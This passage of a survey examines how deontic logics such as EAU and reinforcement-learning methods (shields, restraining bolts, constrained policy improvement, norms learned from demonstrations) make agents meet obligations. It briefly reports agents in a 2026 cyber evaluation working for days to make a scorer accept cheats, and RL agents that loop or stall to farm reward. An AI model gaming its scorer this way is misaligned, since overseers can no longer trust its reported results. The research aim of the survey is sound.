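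Another obligation from the tool was ⊙[α cstit: ¬P≤0.6[F *goal*]]. In the 2022 version of EAU, an upper bound on probability is true only if it holds for every policy the agent might follow next, so its negation means that *some* policy gives the agent more than a 60 per cent chance of reaching the goal. The agent's duty is to remain *able* to reach the goal, rather than to reach it. In this grid the duty was easy to meet, because the agent kept that ability whatever it did first.

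### A "should" that depends on the reward

These obligations depend entirely on the reward. If overtaking is illegal on the lorry's road but the reward omits the law, a car that stays behind the lorry obeys the law but breaks its obligation under EAU.

The duty can also depend on a number that the designer chose for another reason. Let the reward for each step at the roadside be r instead of 0. A breakdown then has a total reward of 10r and a probability of 0.1, so pulling out is worth 27 + r. Staying forever is worth 10. The car ought to pull out if r is −16 and ought to stay if r is −18. A designer who adjusts r to reflect repair costs may reverse the car's duty without noticing.

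An agent that optimises perfectly never breaks a strategic obligation. By definition, it has such an obligation only if every optimal policy guarantees the result, and it is following one of those policies. As Makarova and Abbas (2025) state in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an agent meets its obligation if it acts optimally. The difference between what the agent does and what it should do then measures only how well it optimises, so an agent that perfectly maximises a terrible reward still meets all its strategic obligations.

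People can also choose a bad way to score a test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluation group METR (2026) and Greenblatt (2026) report that agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation in July 2026 worked for days to make the scorer accept cheats.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas can answer this objection because they use obligations to find out what behavior the reward favors. When they say an agent has an obligation, they mean that it brings about the result by acting optimally. A bad obligation therefore helps the designer find a problem with the reward. For example, a car's designer could check ⊙[car s-stit: P≥0.99[G ¬*oncoming*]], an obligation to be almost certain never to enter the oncoming lane. If the car does not have this obligation, acting optimally under the reward does not ensure what the law requires, and the designer can correct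 the reward before anyone drives the car.

The reply shows that the obligations are useful, but they may still be the wrong ones. The designer recognises the bad duty by comparing it with the law, which is not in the model. EAU can establish what the agent should do if the reward expresses what matters, but not whether it does. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026), a paper on a different deontic logic, treats obligation as having the same mathematical structure as expected utility, with moral value in place of personal utility. The calculation is the same in both cases, so somebody has to decide whether the numbers represent moral value.

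EAU's obligations also depend only on which policies are best. Suppose a nurse robot can give a patient medicine on time, give it an hour late or skip it. One reward function makes these worth 10, 6 and 0, and another makes them worth 10, 0 and 6. Under both, the robot ought to give the medicine on time. But if imperfect training means it learns the second-best option, the patient gets the medicine late under the first reward function and not at all under the second. Skalse and Abate think a reward function should rank all policies correctly, because finding the best policy is often impossible in complex environments.

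### Duties to keep an option open

Some duties are hard to express as a reward. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state. The agent can follow this instruction without ever returning, so the instruction concerns what is possible, while an ordinary reward depends only on what the agent does and which states it visits. They note that LTL has the same limit.

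They prove that in any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies just as such an instruction does. But no single reward does so in every environment, unless the instruction does not really depend on what is possible. In the lane system with the trap R′, for example, a designer who wants the car to remain able to reach the left lane can penalise entering R′, where the solid barrier is. If somebody removes the barrier, the penalty serves no purpose, and if somebody builds a new one elsewhere, the reward doesn't discourage the car from entering the new trap. The designer therefore needs to know all the traps in advance, but people often use reinforcement learning because they do not know the environment.

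PCTL can express this ability, as it did in the pilot study's formula about the goal. But the strategic check can give the wrong result because it deletes every action outside the optimal policy. If the optimal policy never returns to the start, the remaining Markov chain has no path back, even though the agent could turn round at any time. We can avoid this by first using the full MDP to label the states from which the agent can return, then deleting the actions outside the optimal policy.

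### A second value function for norms

Makarova and Abbas respond to the dependence on reward by separating an agent's mission from its norms. Their example is a home care robot that reminds an elderly person to take her medication, helps her shower and prepares breakfast. The robot earns a higher reward for finishing these tasks sooner. But the quickest way to do them may conflict with norms: breakfast usually comes after the shower, medication comes after breakfast except on fasting days, and the robot is allowed to let her linger over her coffee.

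They call the mission's reward explicit, and suggest that the norms correspond to a second, implicit reward, R_d. Meeting the norms means acting optimally under R_d. The robot must therefore find the policies that are optimal under R_d, then choose the one among them that is best for the mission. This restores the difference between "does" and "should", because a robot that maximises its explicit reward may still break its obligations.

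However, the designer writes an EAU formula instead of R_d, and Makarova and Abbas doubt that a suitable R_d always exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that Markov rewards, which do not depend on the agent's earlier history, cannot express some tasks. Makarova and Abbas also cite proofs that such rewards cannot express certain LTL requirements, and suspect the same of PCTL.

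We could assign values to whole histories instead, but then we must decide which histories get high values. The obvious criterion is whether a history satisfies the norms, but applying it requires a statement of the norms, which the values were supposed to provide. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge this circularity. It seems to make R_d unnecessary, although stit logics such as Horty's derive obligations from values.

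Probability thresholds cause another problem. Suppose the care robot ought to serve breakfast before the medication with probability at least 0.75. A careful policy always does so, and a hasty one does so half the time. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between them, it complies with probability 0.75, which just meets the norm. The careful policy and the coin toss should then both be optimal according to R_d and have the same expected value. But the value of the coin toss is the average of the careful and hasty policies' values, so the hasty policy must have that value too and also count as optimal, although it breaks the norm. Makarova and Abbas consider only policies without random choices, which excludes this example, but a designer who allows random choices has to treat the threshold as a separate constraint.

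We can also drop R_d and take the norms from something other than values, as Rong and Ding do with their list of allowed actions. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a learning agent whose moral obligations are the conclusions of default rules, which represent reasons for acting. Each obligation corresponds to a set of action sequences that fulfil it, and the program uses reinforcement learning to determine whether an action belongs to one of those sequences. The rules determine the agent's duties, while learning helps it carry them out. People still have to decide whether the rules are good, but they can at least read them.

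## How can a reward-trained agent be made to meet its obligations?

Suppose a designer finds that a trained agent would break a rule she cares about by acting optimally. She can change the agent's policy without changing the reward, which changes what the agent does. She can remove the forbidden actions, which changes what it can do. Or she can change the reward, which changes what the agent should do under Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), the logic that derives duties from rewards.

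### A drone and a playground

In their 2024 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the agent's policy. Their simulated drone flies through high wind to carry a transplant heart across a small grid to a hospital. It receives a reward of 10 at the hospital, where it then remains, and −1 in every other cell. Each move succeeds 70 per cent of the time and otherwise sends the drone in one of the other three directions. The best route under this reward passes over a children's playground, where an accident could spread biohazardous material, so the drone must avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. This roughly doubles the length of its route. The highest probability of avoiding the playground under any policy is 0.998.

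The drone may choose its moves at random, so a policy consists of 64 numbers: the probability of each of four moves in each of the 16 cells outside the hospital. For each number, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas calculate how a small change would affect the drone's expected utility (the utility gradient) and its probability of avoiding the playground (the probability gradient). Their program starts from the policy that is best for the reward and adjusts it in small steps, in one of two ways:

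- **Averaging.** Each step follows the average of the two gradients.
- **Alternating.** While the probability of avoiding the playground is below 0.75, the program follows the probability gradient. Otherwise it follows the utility gradient.

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the reward | near 0 | 142 |
| After averaging | near 1 | just under 110 |
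| After alternating | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

Averaging makes the drone safer than the rule requires, because the method never uses the threshold. For the same reason, it might fall short of the threshold in another environment. Alternating gives up the extra safety for more utility, so the drone still flies over the playground on about one trip in four. If that seems too many, the threshold is too low. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose it for the experiment, and they say that in practice it should come from an analysis of how much risk the people affected will accept. The probability of avoiding the playground also oscillates around 0.75, so a designer who considers the duty non-negotiable has to stop training at a step where the policy is above the threshold.

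They also tried mixing the safest policy with the most rewarding one in 100 proportions. As the share of the rewarding policy grew, the probability of avoiding the playground fell steadily. Utility also fell at first, and began to recover only when that share reached about 40 per cent. By about 50 per cent, the mixture no longer met the threshold. The best acceptable mixture was therefore the safest policy on its own, and alternating gave almost 10 per cent more utility than that.

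Abbas and colleagues report that one gradient calculation takes about 0.3 seconds and that roughly 300 are enough, so the adjustment takes about 90 seconds. They suggest that an agent could adapt this way to new obligations while in use, but they want more experiments first.

### A duty after a slip

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used the same grid for the contrary-to-duty check mentioned earlier. They put a high reward on a checkpoint next to the start, so the drone ought to ensure that it reaches the checkpoint on its next move with probability at least 0.7. If it ends up north of the start instead, it ought to ensure that it returns to the start with probability at least 0.6, so that it can try again. They forced the drone north and confirmed that it had the duty to return.

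The example is less clear-cut than gentle murder, because a drone can end up in the north without breaking its first duty, which is to ensure a 70 per cent chance of reaching the checkpoint. A drone breaks this duty only by choosing to fly north, not if it steers towards the checkpoint and the wind blows it north. The second duty is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the drone's location and the rewards.

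Both duties in this test follow from the reward, unlike the drone's duty to avoid the playground. The experiment includes no further duty that applies once the drone has flown over the playground. The gradient methods also handle only one probability requirement at a time, so they do not train the drone to meet a primary duty and a contrary-to-duty obligation together.

### Improving a policy one state at a time

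Makarova and Abbas look for the policy that earns the most reward among those that meet a norm. They consider norms of the form "reach the target with probability at least λ", with or without a condition on the states along the way. Their method adapts policy improvement, a standard algorithm that changes a policy's action in one state at a time:

1. Find any policy that meets the norm.
2. Calculate the probability of success from each state under the current policy.
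3. In a given state, calculate the probability of success for each action, assuming that the agent takes it once and then goes back to the current policy. Discard the actions for which this probability is below λ. If the target is already out of reach, keep them all.
4. Find the remaining action with the highest expected value, and switch to it if this increases utility.
5. Repeat for the other states until a full round changes nothing.

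The method provably stops at a local optimum, which is a policy that meets the norm and that no permissible change in a single state can improve. It must stop because every change increases utility and there are only finitely many policies, and the final policy meets the norm because every policy along the way does.

The first part of this argument has a gap, because step 3 tests the probability of success from each state separately, while the norm applies to the probability from the starting state. Suppose a robot must reach its depot with probability at least 0.8. It first crosses a yard, where it breaks down with probability 0.2 whatever it does. If it gets across, it can take a careful route, which always succeeds, or a quick one, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and earns more. With the careful route, its overall probability of success is 0.8, which meets the norm. But the quick route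 passes the test in step 3, since 0.9 is above 0.8, so the method switches to it. The overall probability then falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which violates the norm. We can close the gap by recalculating the probability from the starting state before accepting any change.

A local optimum can also be much worse than the best policy. In a test with a robot on a grid of six states, the method began with a policy worth 14.64, improved it to 26.03 and stopped. The best policy that met the norm was worth 78.71. It differed from the policy where the method stopped in two states, and neither change helped without the other.

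Makarova and Abbas therefore let the program sometimes choose at random among the permitted actions. Given enough time, it will try the best policy, but they concede that this amounts to little more than trying everything. They also tested a harder norm on the same grid, which required the robot to reach its goal without first entering a hazard. They ran the program 100 times at each level of randomness, and at the most successful level it found the best policy in 42 runs. They could check which policy was best by listing them all, because the grid has only six states, but this is impossible for most practical problems.

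### What the deontic operator adds

Makarova and Abbas remark that their main theorem and its proof do not use the "purely stit machinery". The drone example does not use it either. The drone's duty is ⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75[G ¬*playground*]], where ⊗ is their symbol for "ought", written ⊙ in earlier sections. If we keep only the probability requirement, P≥0.75[G ¬*playground*], the program makes the same calculations and returns the same policy.

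The drone never has this duty in EAU. An agent has a strategic obligation only if its optimal policies guarantee the result, and the drone's optimal policy almost always takes it over the playground. Adjusting the drone's policy does not change which policy is optimal, because the reward stays the same. Under EAU, the drone ought to make it almost certain that it flies over the playground, so the adjusted drone breaks its duty. The "ought" in the experiment is the designer's demand, and EAU's definition is not used to enforce it. If somebody later resumes training with the original reward, the drone will go back to its old route.

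Before the adjustment, the designer can use the operator to check whether the reward supports her rule, as with the self-driving car. If it does not, further training on that reward will not help. She could not learn this by checking the trained policy alone, since a drone that flies over the playground might just not have finished learning.

The operator also helps after a violation, when the probability requirement alone no longer distinguishes better moves from worse ones. An obligation derived from values can still rank the remaining moves, as it did for the car in the oncoming lane.

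To make the duty true in EAU, a designer has to change the reward, for example by penalizing the agent for entering the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prefer a separate requirement because it is easier to read and because balancing penalties becomes more arbitrary as the number of moral conflicts grows.

### Where else a norm can enter

The main methods differ in what the designer changes and in whether the agent will break a norm if the reward is large enough.

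| Method | What the designer changes | Can a large reward outweigh the norm? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy search with a constraint | The policies the agent may follow | no |
| Supervisor or shield | The actions the agent may take | no |
| Norm-guided learning | A second score, which ranks above the reward | no |
| Restraining bolt | The reward | yes |
| Formula as objective | The goal of training | no |
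| Norms learned from demonstrations | The actions the agent may take | no |

A supervisor, like the one that guided the merchant through the forest, removes forbidden actions while the agent is acting. A shield does the same to enforce a safety requirement. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a shield on 24 randomly generated grids where the agent did not know the rewards in advance. Each grid had a goal worth 10, ten pits worth −10 and ten coins worth 5. The norm was to avoid all the coins with probability above 0.75, which conflicts with the reward for collecting them.

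Agents that learned only from the reward broke no rules while the shield was on, because it controlled what they could do. When the researchers evaluated the learned policies without the shield, the average probability of avoiding the coins was below 0.2. Other agents learned with both the shield and the alternating method. Their probability of avoiding the coins rose and levelled off just below the threshold. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that such agents could eventually work without a shield, which would save computation.

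Policy search requires the probability of each outcome of each action. A designer has this information for a drone on a small grid, but not for an agent that uses a language model to browse the web or write software. Filtering such an agent's proposed actions is easier, since a filter needs only a description of the situation and the action. The filter will miss any violation the description leaves out.

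### Ranking violations above reward

In norm-guided learning, the agent learns to avoid violations instead of relying on a supervisor to prevent them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Neufeld's version. Labels on the states show when the agent breaks a norm. For each action, the agent learns one value for expected violations and another for expected reward. It keeps only the actions with the best value for violations, then picks the one with the highest value for reward. A variant sets a minimum for each value, so that all actions above the minimum for violations count as equally good.

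Under this ordering, no amount of reward can compensate for a violation, but the agent's behavior still depends on how violations are counted. Suppose bandits attack the pacifist merchant in a dangerous area. The merchant is already breaking one norm by being there, and it breaks another if it fights instead of handing over its goods. If the score records only whether a step contains a violation, both actions score the same, so the merchant fights and keeps its goods. If the score counts each violation separately, fighting scores worse, so the merchant hands over its goods.

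Counting violations can also justify breaking a norm now to avoid breaking it more often later. A merchant might enter one dangerous area because the only way round it leads through two others. This seems sensible when the violations are equally serious. But a simple count would also favour one serious offence over two trivial ones, so the designer needs to weight or rank the norms.

### Paying for obedience

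A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, changes the reward itself. In the original technique, by De Giacomo and colleagues, the agent receives extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a formula of LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end. A small automaton keeps track of the history the formula depends on.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) showed that giving an agent extra reward while a norm's formula is true can fail for conditional norms. For example, the formula G(*at tree* → ¬*extract*) forbids a merchant in a game to cut wood when at a tree. The formula is true at every step until the merchant cuts wood, even when no tree is nearby, so the merchant earns the extra reward just by prolonging the game.

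They give an example in which no size of reward works. The merchant is in a dangerous area and can earn 50 points for ore, 50 for wood and 100 for each item it brings to market. Let r be the extra reward for each step without a violation, and let the discount factor be 0.9. Two conditions must hold:

- **Obeying must be better than cutting the wood.** Cutting it earns 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later, and costs one payment of r. So r must be more than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, which is about 103.1.
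- **Obeying must be better than stalling.** The merchant can stay where it is and make 15 useless attempts to escape. This costs 50 points at the end, along with the income from the ore, but brings five more payments of r than going to market. Stalling is worse only if r is less than about 60.0.

No number satisfies both conditions. Neufeld and colleagues observed the same problem in their experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles to collect more rewards.

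Their solution is to punish violations instead of rewarding compliance. They replace each formula with its negation, here F(*at tree* ∧ *extract*), and attach a penalty to satisfying it. As they point out, this resembles Anderson's definition of obligation, in which failing to do what is obligatory implies a sanction. The automaton resets after each violation so the agent can incur the penalty again. Without the reset, a merchant that had entered one dangerous area would incur no further penalty for entering another.

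They tested the method on three sets of norms, training the merchant for 5,000 games on each:

- **A contrary-to-duty obligation.** Entering a dangerous area cost 5 points, and failing to hand over the goods during an attack cost 120. The merchant entered the area it could not avoid, handed over its goods there and kept out of the other one.
- **An exception.** Cutting wood cost 100 points, but a merchant without wood got the 100 points back. It cut wood exactly once.
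- **A deadline.** Missing the market before sunset cost 50 points. The merchant took a shorter and less profitable route, and arrived in time.

The first result shows how separate penalties solve the problem that a single LTL formula could not. The penalties give the merchant one reason to avoid danger and another to behave well if it doesn't avoid it. Under EAU, they also give the merchant new obligations, because complying is now part of its optimal policy.

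An agent will still violate an obligation if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty. The merchant would enter a dangerous area and lose 5 points if the goods beyond it were worth enough. Neufeld and colleagues found their penalties by trial and error, and they hope to calculate the smallest penalties that ensure compliance.

### A rule that no single reward captures

The automaton in a restraining bolt lets the reward depend on earlier events, which a Markov reward cannot do. A small example shows why this can be necessary.

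A hospital robot goes through two corridors and can keep left or right in each. The rule is that it must not change sides, though it may choose either side. Two policies therefore comply: left–left and right–right. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and l₂ and r₂ those in the second, already discounted. The policies have these values:

| Policy | Complies? | Value |
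|---|---|---|
| left–left | yes | l₁ + l₂ |
| right–right | yes | r₁ + r₂ |
| left–right | no | l₁ + r₂ |
| right–left | no | r₁ + l₂ |

The first two values have the same sum as the last two. If both compliant policies were better than both of the others, their values would have a larger sum. No choice of rewards can therefore rank the policies correctly. Adding the robot's side in the first corridor to its state in the second solves the problem, because we can then penalise changing sides directly.

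A designer who only wants the robot to comply can reward it for keeping left in both corridors, which requires no memory. But according to EAU, the robot then ought to keep left and no longer has permission to keep right, so its obligations don't match the rule even though its behaviour complies.

The obligation in this example can still come from values if, as in stit logic, a value function assigns 1 to each whole history in which the robot stays on one side and 0 to the rest. The robot then has a strategic obligation not to change sides, but may choose either side. The Markov reward lacks memory, which LTL has. An LTL formula can pick out the compliant paths, because "left in both corridors or right in both" describes a single course of events. The example therefore does not illustrate the difference between "does" and "should".

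The drone's policy also needed memory. In another test, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas allowed the drone to fly over the playground if it visited the checkpoint, where somebody would inspect its cargo. A policy that visited the checkpoint was worth less than 40, while one that avoided the playground was worth almost 120. They explain that the drone could not change its behaviour after the inspection because its policy depended only on its current cell. If it had remembered the inspection, it could have taken the faster route, and visiting the checkpoint would have been better.

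Their formula for this permission is also weaker than they intended. It requires a visit to the checkpoint only if the drone flies over the playground with probability at least 0.75. A drone that flew over the playground on seven trips out of ten could skip the checkpoint and still comply.

### Formulas as training objectives

Some researchers train an agent to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula, an approach that Neufeld and colleagues trace to work by Ding and colleagues in 2011. For the drone, the formula might be F *hospital* ∧ G ¬*playground*. Unlike a threshold of 0.75, this objective favours any increase in the probability of success, however small the increase and however much longer the drone takes.

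Like the LTL rules for the car in the oncoming lane, this approach gives no guidance after a violation. Once the wind has blown the drone over the playground, every policy has zero probability of success, so delivering the heart scores no better than not delivering it, although the patient still needs it.

One remedy is to give each norm its own formula and weight. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) describes earlier methods of this kind by Kasenberg and Scheutz. When norms conflict, the agent minimises the total weight of the norms it violates, and suspends as few as possible for as short a time as possible. With separate formulas, the drone would still have a reason to reach the hospital. According to Scheutz and Little, these methods have formal guarantees but are feasible only in small environments and do not represent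 obligations and prohibitions explicitly.

### Norms learned from watching

In all these methods, somebody supplies the norms. Scheutz and Little instead have an agent learn the norms from demonstrations by others who follow them. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, the agent treats that action as obligatory there. If they take different actions, it treats each as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden until it has evidence to the contrary. The agent then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

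They tested this in a simulated supermarket whose norms included bans on shoplifting, collisions and blocking the exit. The first task was to fetch a shopping basket. Of the shop's 437 locations, 349 were relevant. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner derived a single obligatory action for 278 (80 per cent) of the relevant locations. It had to choose for itself only in the rest, and could fetch the basket almost every time from the start of training. An agent without demonstrations needed about 1,500 practice runs to do well.

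In the full shopping task, an agent learning without demonstrations could commit more than 50 violations in a single early run. Scheutz and Little report that their learner, which learns from demonstrations, commits none, even during training. But the demonstrations came from agents that had learned by trial and error. The agent that fetched the basket had received a penalty of 50 for each violation, so somebody had already stated the norms, and an agent had broken them while learning.

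The method infers what an agent should do from what other agents do. All 1,000 demonstrations of the first task came from one trained agent, which lost a point for every step it took. If that agent always turned left at a shelf because that way was shorter, the learner would infer that turning right was forbidden. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the learner classifies as obligatory may only be the best one. This mistake is harmless if the learner only has to fetch a basket, but it matters if someone asks it for the shop's rules.

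The method also assumes that actions always succeed. In the drone's windy grid, a learner could end up in a state that no demonstrator had visited, where it would treat every action as forbidden and have no guidance for getting out. Scheutz and Little hope that more general norms would help in such cases. A second program looks for these norms by comparing shopping trips at the locations they share and recording which facts changed between those locations. From one trip where the shopper bought chicken and another where the shopper bought lettuce, it inferred that a shopper ought at some point to have a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. If both had bought chicken, it could also have inferred a duty to buy chicken.
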